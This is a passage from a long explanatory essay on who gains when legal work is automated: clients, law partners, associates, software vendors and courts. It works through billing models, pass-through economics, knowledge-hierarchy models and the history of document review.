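# Automation of Legal Services and Who Gains From It: Lawyers, Clients and Firms

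## How legal work is produced, priced and shared out

Legal services are the advice, documents and court representation that lawyers and a few other providers supply to people and organisations. In the United States they brought in roughly $447 billion in 2025, the sum of the four quarters in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5411*. That series includes law firms and related businesses such as property-title offices but excludes tax-exempt legal aid. Most legal work is reading, writing and talking. Software has been doing more of the reading and writing for decades, and generative AI, which produces text on request, has sped this up since 2022.

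Automating a legal task saves time, and lawyers' time is expensive. If a letter that took five hours now takes one, the four hours saved may mean a smaller bill for the client, more profit for the law firm's owners, an easier week for the lawyer, or income for the company that sells the software. Who benefits depends on who does the task and the terms of payment, as well as on the technology.

### One lawsuit and one tenancy dispute

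Suppose a refrigerator maker wants to sue its supplier over a batch of faulty compressors. During intake, the first stage, an in-house lawyer (one employed by the company) collects the contract and customer complaints, decides that the claim is worth pursuing and hires a law firm. An equity partner, who owns part of the firm and shares in its profits, takes on the case. A paralegal (a trained assistant without a licence to practise) checks that the firm does not already act for the supplier and opens the file. An associate (a salaried lawyer with no share of the profits) then researches the law. Databases replaced the library long ago, and AI assistants now return a written memo with citations, which the associate has to check.

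The associate then drafts the complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit, and the partner revises it. The supplier's lawyers must answer it point by point, and software already does much of this work. Henderson (2024), in *Legal Market Landscape Report*, a study for the State Bar of California, describes LegalMation, a tool developed for Walmart's legal department that reads a complaint and drafts the answer, along with the document requests and written questions that usually come next. A similar system cut an associate's time on the task from 16 hours to three or four minutes, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models*, which is based on interviews at ten of the 100 highest-earning American firms.

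Each side can also demand the other's relevant documents, which between two companies may mean hundreds of thousands of emails. In document review, associates, paralegals and lawyers on short contracts read these to decide which are relevant, confidential or risky. They often use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' sample decisions and ranks or sorts the rest. Most such lawsuits end in a settlement. The partner and the in-house lawyer negotiate it themselves, though software can summarise the evidence and draft the agreement. If negotiations fail, the partner argues the case before a judge, and the associate prepares the outlines and the questions for witnesses.

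Suppose a landlord goes to court to evict a tenant who stopped paying rent two months ago because the heating failed. A legal aid office, which gives free help to people on low incomes, might take her case, but Henderson notes that California's legal aid organisations expect to fully serve only about 30% of the problems people bring to them. If the office turns her away, she becomes a self-represented litigant, a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer ("pro se" in American courts), and must do every task herself. She works out from the summons when she must reply, and looks up the rules on repairs on the court's website or asks a chatbot. For document review, she goes through a folder of text messages, photographs and bank statements. She writes her answer on a court form, perhaps with an online tool that asks questions and fills in the boxes. She then negotiates with the landlord's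 lawyer in the corridor and speaks for herself at a hearing that may last a few minutes. The landlord's lawyer handles many of these cases and works from templates.

In the compressor case, software removes hours that a firm would have billed to a client. The tenant doesn't pay for a lawyer's hours, so she gains only if the software helps her keep the flat, leave on better terms or lose fewer days to the dispute. The tools available to her also do less, because companies that sell to the public cannot give legal advice. Henderson thinks this is a likely reason investors put about twenty times as much money into software for lawyers and businesses as into software for consumers.

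### How a law firm turns hours into profit

A large law firm sells its lawyers' time in billable hours, which are hours of work charged to a client at an agreed rate. The worked rate is the average hourly price agreed for the hours the firm works, before write-offs and unpaid bills. Multiplying the hours by the worked rate gives the fees worked. Firms do not collect all of these fees, because partners strike hours off bills that look too long, clients dispute other hours, and a few clients do not pay. Firms were collecting 90.3% of fees worked in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which draws on the results of 184 American firms. The share was lowest for associates' work, at 85.6%.

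The following example of how a firm profits from its associates uses invented figures, except for the 85.6% collection rate. An associate works 1,800 billable hours in a year at a worked rate of $500, which produces $900,000 in fees, and the firm collects $770,400 of that. Salary and benefits cost $300,000, and the associate's share of rent, support staff and technology costs another $250,000, leaving the firm a profit of $220,400. Leverage is the number of employed lawyers per equity partner. At a leverage of three, each equity partner receives $661,200 from associates' work, in addition to income from the partner's own hours.

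Suppose software then removes 300 of the 1,800 hours and the firm finds no new work to fill them. If the client would have paid for those hours at the usual collection rate, the firm loses 300 × $500 × 0.856, or $128,400. Because its costs stay the same, a one-sixth cut in hours reduces profit on the associate by more than half, from $220,400 to $92,000.

The loss is far smaller if the firm was already writing off the 300 hours. In the example, 14.4% of the associate's time, about 259 hours, earned nothing. Removing those hours costs the firm nothing, and removing the other 41 costs it about $20,400. Thomson Reuters argues that AI is in fact taking over work that clients were not paying for. This is plausible, but Thomson Reuters measured how much firms write off, not which hours the software removed. It also sells AI software to law firms, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion.

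Pay and benefits for lawyers and others who bill their time take 32% of the average firm's revenue in the Thomson Reuters data. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Nonfarm proprietors' income* puts the 2024 income of partners and sole practitioners across the whole industry, not only at large firms, at $124.7 billion. That is about 31% of the $405.8 billion in revenue the Census Bureau reports for that year. The comparison is rough because the two agencies define the industry differently and the owners' income includes what they earn from their own legal work.

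### Hourly, fixed and contingent fees

When a client pays by the hour, saving time first lowers the client's bill, unless the firm raises its rate or finds other work to do on the case. The Association of Legal Administrators' *The Future of the Billable Hour* considers whether software that shrinks a firm's own bills is a bad investment, and suggests fixed fees as one solution. A fixed fee, or flat fee, is a price agreed for a whole piece of work, however long it takes. The firm keeps the savings from faster work until the client or a cheaper rival forces the next price down. The share of a cost reduction that reaches buyers as lower prices, which economists call pass-through, depends heavily on competition.

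A contingent fee is a share of what the client wins, often around a third in American injury cases, and the client pays no fee if they lose. Under this arrangement too, the lawyer keeps the time that automation saves, and can afford to accept smaller claims. Some firms also sell subscriptions. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) describes a version in which clients pay a monthly fee for access to AI-supported legal services.

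Companies still pay for most legal work by the hour. Thomson Reuters reports that 90% of the spending in Legal Tracker, its data on corporate legal departments, is billed at standard hourly rates. In LexisNexis CounselLink's *2026 Trends Report* (2026), which draws on invoices for work that law firms completed in 2025, alternatives to hourly billing averaged 8.3%, though they reached 27% of matters in employment law and 22% in intellectual property. The estimate in the Harvard interviews was looser, at least 80% hourly.

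Smaller firms vary more in how they bill. Ambrogi (2026), in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, cites data from 8am, which sells billing and payment software. In that data, small and midsized firms that bill only by the hour outnumber those that bill only by flat fee nearly five to one, and flat fees became less common over the past year. Many firms use both. *Law Firms Embrace AFAs, But Clients Want More Flexibility*, from Best Law Firms, reports that 73% of firms offering alternatives to hourly billing offer flat fees and 62% offer contingency fees, but these percentages do not measure how often clients choose these arrangements.

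Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026), a vendor-sponsored article, reports that 53% of matters in the UK and Ireland are billed at a fixed fee and 32% by the hour. These figures count a simple will and a two-year lawsuit as one matter each, so hourly billing probably brings in much more than 32% of revenue.

### Two markets

The refrigerator maker and the tenant belong to markets with little in common. Henderson estimated how much American law firms received from each kind of client in 2022.

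| Client | Number | Paid to law firms | Average per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 333 million | $93.3 billion | $280 |
| Businesses with revenue under $1 million | 4.4 million | $20.8 billion | $4,726 |
| $1 million to $25 million | 1.5 million | $75.7 billion | $50,581 |
| $25 million to $100 million | 73,150 | $41.0 billion | $560,492 |
| $100 million to $2.5 billion | 24,791 | $58.8 billion | $2.4 million |
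| $2.5 billion to $6.7 billion | 1,011 | $22.3 billion | $22.1 million |
| Fortune 500 | 500 | $43.5 billion | $87 million |
| Governments | 90,888 | $11.7 billion | $128,730 |

The split between individuals and organisations comes from Census data. Henderson divided the business spending by company size using industry benchmarks, so those rows are less certain. The gap is still very large. The average person spends $280 a year on legal services, which is less than the $308 that solo and small-firm lawyers in California charge per hour on average.

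Companies can also do legal work themselves. The median company employs about three lawyers per $1 billion of revenue and sends 93% of its outside legal spending to law firms, according to Major, Lindsey & Africa's *2026 ACC Law Department Benchmarking Report* (2026). About 100 large firms receive 51.2% of the client spending in the LexisNexis invoices.

Individuals' share of legal receipts fell from 52.2% in 1972 to 25.4% in 2017. Henderson attributes this to cost disease, the tendency of labour-intensive services to become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, which keep getting cheaper to make, until people stop buying those services. The later part of the decline is less certain. Furlong's *The coming revival of the PeopleLaw sector* gives a 2007 figure of 29.1% from the same data series, which implies a drop of nearly four points in ten years. But the U.S. Census Bureau's quarterly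 survey, in *Revenue from Households for 5411*, shows the household share of all legal revenue rising from about 20% in 2007 to 27% in 2017 and 31% in the second quarter of 2025.

The two sources roughly agree on the level in 2017 but disagree on the direction of change. Governments paid 5% in the same quarter of 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Revenue from Governments for 5411*. Businesses paid $294.9 billion, or 66%, over the whole of 2025, according to the Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411*. Individuals seem to account for between a quarter and a third of the money.

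Revenue figures leave out people who buy no legal services. Furlong cites a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In the survey that Henderson uses, Californian households of all incomes averaged 2.5 legal problems a year. For people who now buy no legal services, cheaper legal work would matter mainly because they could get help they would otherwise go without.

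### What counts as a gain, and who can take it

A productivity gain means more legal work of the same quality from the same hours, or the same work from fewer. Under hourly billing, revenue equals hours × worked rate × the share collected, a formula that doesn't include output. The industry's standard measure of "demand" is also a count of billable hours. A firm that halved the time it spent on every brief and won no extra work would therefore report a sharp fall in demand, even though its productivity had doubled.

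Fees can also rise without lawyers getting more done in an hour. In 2025 the average firm in the Thomson Reuters data worked 1.9% more hours at a worked rate 7.3% higher. Fees worked therefore rose by about 9%, but that figure does not measure output per hour. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Rates Report 2026* (2025) shows that rates have risen since 2006 while hours have stayed roughly stable.

A gain on one task also shrinks when spread over a whole case. The complaint-answering system in the Harvard interviews made that task at least 240 times faster, but if the task takes up 5% of the hours in a lawsuit, the lawsuit needs only about 5% fewer hours. Lawyers may also spend the saved hours on other work. Nine in ten of the firms expected AI to improve the service clients receive as well as make it cheaper, and the dominant view was that total hours would hold steady or grow as lawyers spent more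 time on analysis and strategy. Better analysis would benefit clients, but neither hours nor revenue can confirm that it happens. The interviews covered only the firms, and the researcher heard second-hand that clients agreed.

Seven groups stand to gain or lose from a saving of time:

- Clients gain if the bill falls, if they get better or faster work for the same bill, or if a lower price lets them buy help they used to go without.
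- Equity partners gain if the firm's costs fall further than its prices.
- Employed lawyers gain through higher pay or shorter days, and lose if firms need fewer of them.
- Support staff, such as paralegals and secretaries, face the same choice with less bargaining power.
- Software vendors gain through what firms, legal departments and the public pay for their products. Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, counts CoCounsel, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, Harvey and Legora as the big names in legal AI.
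- Opponents gain if the other side's speed shortens the dispute. They lose if it brings them more demands to answer, as a tenant would if landlords could file eviction cases at almost no cost.
- Courts gain from clearer papers and lose time if there are many more of them.

Several of these parties can share the savings. Suppose a brief that took ten hours at $500 an hour now takes two, which frees $4,000 worth of time. If the firm charges a fixed fee of $3,500 and pays $300 for the software, the client saves $1,500, the vendor receives $300 and the firm gains $2,200, some of which may go to the associate as pay. This assumes the firm can bill the eight freed hours to other clients at $500 each. Otherwise, the firm takes in $3,200 after paying for the software, instead of $5,000, and still pays the associate the same salary, so it is $1,800 worse off.

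## What economic theory predicts about who gains

If a matter takes 100 hours at a worked rate of $600, the client pays $60,000. Each hour costs the firm $250 in salaries, rent and support, so the matter costs the firm $25,000 and leaves a margin of $35,000. If AI then cuts the work to 60 hours, the firm's cost falls by $10,000, to $15,000. Who gains depends on what the client pays afterwards.

| Pricing after AI | Client pays | Firm's cost | Firm's margin | Client's gain | Firm's gain |
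|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate stays at $600 | $36,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | −$14,000 |
| Fixed fee of $60,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Hourly rate rises to about $833 | $50,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Rate stays at $600 and the firm sells the 40 freed hours to others | $36,000, plus $24,000 from others | $25,000 | $35,000 | $24,000 | $0 |

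If automation saves 40 hours of work and the firm keeps its rate at $600 an hour, the client saves $24,000. The firm's costs fall by only $10,000, and the other $14,000 comes out of the partners' profit, because they earned a $350 margin on each hour. Partners can avoid this loss by charging a fixed fee or raising the rate. They can also keep the rate and sell the 40 hours to other clients, in which case nobody loses and those clients get more work done, but the firm has to find clients who will pay $600 an hour for that time.

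The first three rows assume that the firm saves $250 for every hour of work that disappears. Associates are on salary, so for a while the firm goes on paying the full $25,000. At the $600 rate, its margin then drops to $11,000, and the partners lose exactly what the client gains. Under a fixed fee, the firm makes no extra money either, and its associates just work fewer hours. To keep its original margin by raising the rate, the firm would have to charge $1,000 an hour, which would bring the client's bill back to $60,000. The firm's costs fall only when it fills the freed time with other work or employs fewer people.

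### How much of the saving reaches the client

In the table, pass-through (the client's gain as a share of the fall in cost) is zero under the fixed fee, 100% if the hourly rate rises to $833 and 240% if it stays at $600.

Competition pushes pass-through towards 100%. If many firms do the matter equally well, own the same software and can take on more work without their cost per matter rising, they will undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost. A firm asking $60,000 would lose the work to one asking $50,000, which would still make a large profit. In such a market the client would have paid about $25,000 before AI and about $15,000 after it. The $35,000 margin in the example could not have lasted there, so its size suggests that something keeps rivals away, such as the firm's reputation or the client's difficulty in judging quality beforehand.

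Clients get less, even from competing firms, when lawyers are scarce. The textbook formula for a competitive market is

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where the supply elasticity is the percentage by which firms offer more work when the price rises by one per cent. If both elasticities are 1, half the saving reaches clients. The rest goes to whoever owns the scarce skill, which can mean employed lawyers, through higher pay.

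A firm with market power can raise its price without losing all its clients, so it picks the price that earns it the most profit. That price depends on how many clients leave as it rises. Suppose the number of clients falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $95,000. The most profitable price is then halfway between $95,000 and the firm's cost. If AI cuts that cost from $25,000 to $15,000, the price falls from $60,000 to $55,000, so the client gets half the saving.

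The answer changes if each 1% increase in price drives away about 1.7% of clients, whatever the starting price. The most profitable price is then always 2.4 times cost, so it falls with cost from $60,000 to $36,000, which is also the bill at an unchanged hourly rate. The firm earns less on each matter but gets 2.4 times as many, so its total profit rises by 44%. A partner who keeps the rate at $600 may therefore be serving the firm well, if clients really are that responsive to price.

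If one firm gets the software first, its rivals still need $25,000 to do the work, so the first firm has little reason to cut its price and can keep the whole $10,000 saving until they buy the same product. The vendor can take part of that saving, since a firm on fixed fees would pay up to $10,000 a matter for the software, but competition among vendors lowers the charge. A firm that bills by the hour and has no other work waiting loses $14,000 by adopting the software. It may adopt anyway if the client could take the matter to a rival for $36,000, because it would otherwise lose its entire $35,000 margin.

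### Whether lawyers end up with more work or less

Employed lawyers are affected more by how many hours clients buy than by the firm's margin on any one matter. Faster work reduces the hours spent on each matter, but lower prices bring in more matters. The net effect on hours depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

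Call the elasticity ε and let it be the same at every price. In the example each matter takes 0.6 times as long as before. If the bill also falls to 0.6 of its old level, clients bring 0.6^(−ε) times as many matters, and total hours change by the product of the two:

hours after ÷ hours before = 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 0.6^(1−ε)

At an elasticity of 1, the extra matters exactly fill the freed time, as they do for the firm that resells its 40 hours. Lawyers work less if the elasticity is below 1 and more if it is above 1. These results assume that the client gets the full 40% cut. The next table adds a firm that passes on only half of it and one that passes on none.

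| Elasticity | Bill falls 40% | Bill falls 20% | Bill stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hours fall 23% | hours fall 33% | hours fall 40% |
| 1 | no change | hours fall 25% | hours fall 40% |
| 1.5 | hours rise 29% | hours fall 16% | hours fall 40% |

If the bill drops by only 20%, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.3 to keep total hours from falling. Partners and associates therefore have different interests in pricing. Keeping a fixed fee unchanged gives partners the highest margin on each matter but leaves associates with the least work.

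The price elasticity of demand for legal services has to be measured, and it probably differs a good deal between clients. A company facing a lawsuit has to answer it at almost any price, but many households that now buy no legal help might buy some if it cost a third as much.

Cheaper legal work also changes how many disputes there are. In *AI and the law*, Thompson (2024) separates two effects. When drafting costs less, people write contracts that cover more of what might go wrong, and fewer disputes reach court. When litigation costs less, people have less reason to write careful contracts and more reason to sue. On balance, Thompson expects fewer lawsuits in commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where almost any gap in a contract is expensive, and more in commodity trading and mass consumer goods. Litigation should also rise in accident cases, where there is usually no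 contract to improve. These predictions assume, for simplicity, that the two effects are of similar size.

Thompson adds that cheaper trials weaken the incentive to settle, as the 100-hour example shows. The plaintiff expects to win $250,000 at trial, the defendant expects to lose only $150,000, and a trial would cost each side $60,000 in fees. The plaintiff will accept anything above $190,000 and the defendant will pay up to $210,000, so they settle. If fees fall to $36,000 a side, the plaintiff will accept no less than $214,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $186,000, so they go to trial. The lawyers then bill $72,000 for a trial that would not have happened at the higher fees, and the two clients together are $72,000 worse off than if they had settled.

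### Juniors, partners and software

The analysis so far has treated every hour of legal work as the same, but law firms employ both associates and partners, and AI can help one group while competing with the other.

Economists usually study who gains from automation with a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000. It starts from tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and cannot fully write down. Only the person who has such knowledge can apply it, so an expert's time is scarce and organisations try not to use it on easy problems. Less knowledgeable workers take every problem first, solve the common ones and pass the exceptions up to a more knowledgeable "solver". Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy, and the relationship between an associate and a partner in a law firm fits it well.

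Garicano's (2025) slides, *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, reduce the model to a few lines. Problems vary evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge *z* solves a problem with probability *z* and otherwise passes it to a solver, which takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time. One solver can therefore support 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers. With invented numbers, if associates solve 60% of their problems and each referral takes the partner half as long as the associate spends on a matter, a partner can support five associates. If an AI assistant raises the associates' success rate to 80%, the partner can support ten. Each partner then profits from twice as many associates if clients bring twice as much work, but if the amount of work stays the same, the firm needs half as many partners and the same number of associates.

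In that calculation, AI only advises the associate. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, also consider AI that replaces the associate or the partner. They call AI "autonomous" if it can both do the work and advise, and "non-autonomous" if it can only advise. They ask who earns more once everyone has found a new position.

When autonomous AI performs at about the level of a junior, the best experts supervise AI instead of people. The remaining juniors have to get help from less able seniors while competing with AI for routine work, so the least knowledgeable lose and the most knowledgeable gain. Some of the better juniors move up into problem-solving roles. When autonomous AI performs at the level of a senior, the least knowledgeable people gain because they get expert help cheaply, and the most knowledgeable gain because AI does their routine work.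 The weaker seniors return to routine tasks. Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable most, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

Much of the AI use in law firms looks like the first case. When an AI assistant drafts a research memo and an associate checks it, the AI does the junior's work and the associate takes on a solver's role. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of lawyers who work on mergers, in which juniors had shifted from document review towards legal analysis and contact with clients. The survey is weak evidence because Litera, which ran it, sells software to law firms.

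In this model everyone finds something to do, because there are always more problems than computers and people can handle. So it can show whose pay rises, but not how many lawyers lose their jobs. In a set of slides, Garicano drops this assumption and considers computing power so plentiful that it costs nothing. Autonomous AI that knows more than nearly all humans would then do most of the work, and people would contribute nothing. If AI could only advise, everyone would work with it and produce the same amount, and wages would bunch together. With computing power that plentiful, whether lawyers earned anything would depend on whether a rule required a human lawyer to do the work.

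Associates also learn by doing routine work. Ide (2025) models this in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* and finds that competing firms automate more early-career work than is good for society. In law, a plausible reason is that a firm bears the cost of training an associate now, while much of the benefit goes to the associate and later employers. Today's partners would gain from the automation, but clients twenty years from now would have fewer experienced lawyers to choose from.

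### Which tasks disappear, and what that does to pay

David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), argue that automation's effect on pay depends on whether it replaces the easy or the hard parts of a job. If software does the easy tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If software does the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment can grow while pay falls.

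Automation can remove either the easy or the expert part of a legal job. A litigation associate whose emails are sorted by software is left with mostly analysis and strategy, but if the software writes the legal argument, the associate only uploads documents and formats the filing. One product can have both effects in the same firm, since a drafting assistant may take over the dull part of a partner's work and the most skilled part of a paralegal's.

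Johnson (2026) sorts new technology by whether it makes workers' skills more valuable. The categories include "expertise-leveling" technology, which lets less expert people do what experts do, and technology that creates new tasks for experts. Only the last is unambiguously good for workers. Checking AI drafts for invented cases is a new legal task, but how much it pays will depend on how many people can do it.

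Who gains also depends on whether a firm can separate a task from the rest of the job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) distinguish two kinds of job in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. When tasks are easy to separate, AI takes over some of them entirely and the worker keeps a narrower job. These workers lose out once demand is inelastic enough. When tasks are hard to separate, AI helps the worker but cannot replace part of the job, and the worker keeps a share of the revenue. Document review is easy to separate, and firms have long sent it to contract lawyers. Negotiating a settlement is harder to separate from months of work on the evidence.

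A talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists three things that keep tasks together in one job: the need to coordinate actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that nobody can measure separately. Its example is radiology, which is still among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, years after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that machines would displace radiologists. According to the same summary, the price of tasks with clear, checkable answers will collapse unless growing demand, regulation or a preference for humans protects the workers. Legal work includes both kinds of task, so a single forecast for all lawyers would probably be wrong for many of them.

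### When the client can do without the firm

All of these models keep the work in a law firm, but clients can also take it away. Garicano and Thomas Hubbard, in a 2009 study of American law firms, found that specialisation and the costs of dealing with outsiders help determine which areas of law a firm covers. A lawyer who handles company sales often needs a tax specialist at short notice, and can brief a colleague more quickly than a stranger. If software can answer routine tax questions, the two lawyers have less reason to work at the same firm.

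The same reasoning applies to how a law firm and its client divide work. A specialist spends years learning a field and then uses that knowledge for many clients. A company with 100 hours of such work a year would leave its own specialist idle most of the time. In *The vanishing advantage of specialization*, a 2026 paper for the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, Garicano argues that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and move work to their clients. Clients would then keep much of the gain, and law firms would lose entire matters.

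Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, build on that argument and question how far it applies. They model whether a person hires a lawyer, whether a company does legal work itself, and whether a company that buys the work chooses an expensive firm or a cheaper one. All three researchers work for micro1, which produces and publishes three of the legal AI benchmarks cited in the paper. That is a reason for care with the paper's discussion of what AI can do, though the model does not use the benchmark scores.

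A person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or give up, and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. In an invented example, a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person going alone wins 40% of the time and finds the paperwork as burdensome as paying $2,000. People then give up on claims worth less than $5,000, represent themselves on claims between $5,000 and $10,000, and hire a lawyer above that. If AI halves the burden of the paperwork, people represent themselves on claims between $2,500 and $12,500.

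The newcomers at the bottom of the range used to get nothing, and those at the top used to pay a lawyer, so lawyers lose them as clients. Someone with an $11,000 claim wins half as often alone as with a lawyer, but comes out $600 ahead on average because there is no $6,000 fee. Courts would see more self-represented litigants lose, even though each had chosen sensibly.

The model holds the chances of winning fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that AI writes better arguments for people without lawyers or leads them into mistakes. It also leaves out the other side, which has to answer the extra claims, and the court that hears them.

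For a company the question is how often the work comes up. Doing it in-house means a fixed yearly cost, for people with the right knowledge and for supervision, plus a smaller cost per matter. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, in-house work pays if the company has at least

q* = F ÷ (p − c)

matters a year, where F is the fixed cost, p the law firm's price and c the in-house cost of one matter. Return to the 100-hour matter, with a fixed cost of $175,000 and in-house lawyers who cost the same per hour as the firm's. Before AI the threshold is 175,000 ÷ (60,000 − 25,000), or five matters a year.

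AI then lowers the cost of a matter to $15,000 for both the company and the firm. If the firm keeps its fixed fee at $60,000, a company with as few as four matters a year saves money by bringing the work in-house. The threshold stays at five matters if the fee falls to $50,000 and rises to nine if it falls to $36,000. A firm that keeps the saving gives clients more reason to bring their work in-house, and the risk of losing them limits its price even if no other firm competes for the work.

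Garicano's argument also depends on the fixed cost falling, which AI might cause by making a field easier to learn. If that cost also drops by 40%, to $105,000, the threshold falls to three matters at a price of $60,000 or $50,000. At $36,000 it falls to five, the same as the original threshold. Work moves in-house on a large scale only if AI cuts the client's costs faster than the firm cuts its price. Zhang and colleagues treat the direction as uncertain for this reason, and their employment data show no clear movement of lawyers into client companies after 2022.

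### Why an expensive firm's price can rise when its rivals improve

Companies that keep buying outside legal help choose between premium firms and cheaper ones. Premium firms charge the highest prices, and clients pick them for their reputation, specialised judgment or an existing relationship. In the model, a client pays the premium when the expected gain from a better outcome, plus the value of the relationship, exceeds the difference in price. The expected gain is the increase in the chance of success multiplied by the amount at stake, so raising that chance from 90% to 92% is worth $200,000 on a $10 million deal and $10,000 on a $500,000 one.

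Clients also decide whether their lawyers may use AI. In the model, the benefit of allowing it is fixed, while the risk grows with the size of the matter. A client who expects to gain $20,000 in speed and quality, and expects harm equal to 1% of the amount at stake, would allow AI on matters up to $2 million and forbid it on larger ones. Premium firms would then handle most of the largest matters, mostly without AI, while cheaper firms could use AI to compete for the rest.

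A small example shows the effect on prices. Each matter costs a premium firm $300. Fifty clients would pay up to $1,000 before turning to a cheaper rival, and another fifty would pay up to $700. The firm has to charge everyone the same price. At $1,000 it handles 50 matters and makes a profit of $35,000. At $700 it handles 100 and makes $40,000, so it charges $700.

The cheaper rival then adopts AI and offers better service. Nothing changes for the first fifty clients, who forbid AI. The second fifty now find the rival more attractive and would pay the premium firm only $600. The firm would earn $30,000 by selling 100 matters at $600, but it can still earn $35,000 by charging $1,000. It therefore raises its price to $1,000, sells half as many matters as before and earns $5,000 less than it did at the start.

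Clients who left the premium firm for the better rival gain $100 each, while those who stayed pay $300 more for the same service. The rival takes on fifty more matters. If one looked only at the premium firm's price, AI would appear to have made the firm stronger.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that each client group's demand falls exponentially with price at a rate λ, which is higher for more price-sensitive clients. If the premium firm doesn't use AI itself, its most profitable markup over cost is 1 divided by the average λ of the work it sells. If λ is 0.002 for clients who forbid AI and 0.005 for those who allow it, and the firm sells equal amounts of both kinds of work, the average is 0.0035 and the markup is $286. If the price-sensitive work shrinks to a quarter of the total, the average falls to 0.00275 and the markup rises to $364. So when a better rival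 takes price-sensitive work from the premium firm, the premium firm raises its price and sells less.

A premium firm whose clients mostly forbid AI gains little from buying it, since it can use the software on only a small part of its work. A cheaper firm with flexible clients can cut its costs and win business. If the premium firm does adopt AI, its lower costs and better service both lead it to lower its price, because price-sensitive work becomes more profitable and easier to keep. The cheaper firm's adoption still pushes the premium firm's price up, so when both adopt, that price can rise or fall.

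The prediction depends heavily on the firm charging every client the same price, but large firms negotiate rates with individual clients. If the firm in the example could quote separate prices, it would charge the first group $1,000 throughout and cut the second group's price from $700 to $600, so nobody would pay more because the rival had improved. The firm's average price could still rise if it lost cheaper matters. With 50 matters at $1,000 and 50 at $700, the average is $850. If half of the cheaper matters leave and prices stay the same, it becomes $900. The paper's figures on law firm rates cannot separate this change in mix from a higher price for the same work.

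Zhang and colleagues also hold the cheaper firm's fee fixed, though a firm that saves time with AI might well lower it. A lower fee would make that firm more attractive to every client, including those who forbid AI. In the example, a $300 cut brings the premium firm's best price back down to $700, and a deeper cut lowers it further. With the exponential demand in the paper, the fee cut instead raises the premium price further, because the most price-sensitive clients leave the premium firm fastest. The outcome depends on the shape of demand, which the paper assumes and does not estimate.

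The assumption that most needs evidence is that clients who forbid AI care less about price. This is plausible for a bank with a huge lawsuit and secrets to protect. But large companies also have professional buyers who know what AI can save and may be the first to insist on it. Zhang and colleagues describe the link as something to test. If the clients who allow AI are instead the less price-sensitive ones, the same formula makes the premium firm's price fall when a rival improves.

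## Earlier automation of legal work: research databases, document review software and online forms

Document review moved from people to software in stages over about thirty years, which makes it the best available test of the theory. Online legal research and online forms also changed in that period, but different groups benefited.

### Rooms of associates and the first searches

In a lawsuit, the two sides exchange documents in a process called discovery. When the documents were on paper, firms had associates read all of them. Harvard Law School's *Legal Informatics* calls this work a "cash cow" and describes a client who could pay for the litigation or the discovery, but not both. In 1978, during a government antitrust case against CBS, five television studios examined six million documents for more than $2.2 million, or about 37 cents each. The $2.2 million figure comes from a New York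 Times article by John Markoff, quoted in Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011).

Computers first helped with legal work by searching documents for words. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search system on just under 40,000 documents collected for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two experienced paralegals turned each request into searches and revised them until the lawyer believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

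Blair and Maron then measured precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that were retrieved. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20%. The lawyers could see that most of the retrieved documents were useful, but not how many relevant ones they had missed. To estimate that number, the researchers drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved collection most likely to hold relevant documents, and the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. The researchers did not sample the rest, so true recall may have been lower. The searches missed relevant documents because nobody can foresee all the words that other people will use for a subject.

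### Cheaper readers

Email then multiplied the documents that had to be reviewed, and companies looked for cheaper reviewers. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, paid under $10 an hour for review in India that would have cost $60 to $85 in the United States, according to ABA Journal's *E-Discovery Rule Changes Boost Legal Outsourcing to India*. DuPont saved $500,000 in 2006 by using a Chicago company with reviewers in India and the Philippines. Large American firms were charging $150 to $250 an hour for the same task, a lawyer at Del Monte Foods told the ABA Journal. The Indian business was still small, with an estimated 600 to 800 lawyers and $80 million a year, according to ABA Journal's *Manhattan Work at Mumbai Prices*.

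In the United States, firms and specialist companies hired contract lawyers by the hour for single projects. One such lawyer wrote in the ABA Journal that reading 100 documents an hour paid the same as reading 30 and only ended the project sooner. A veteran colleague complained after the writer read too many documents on the first day.

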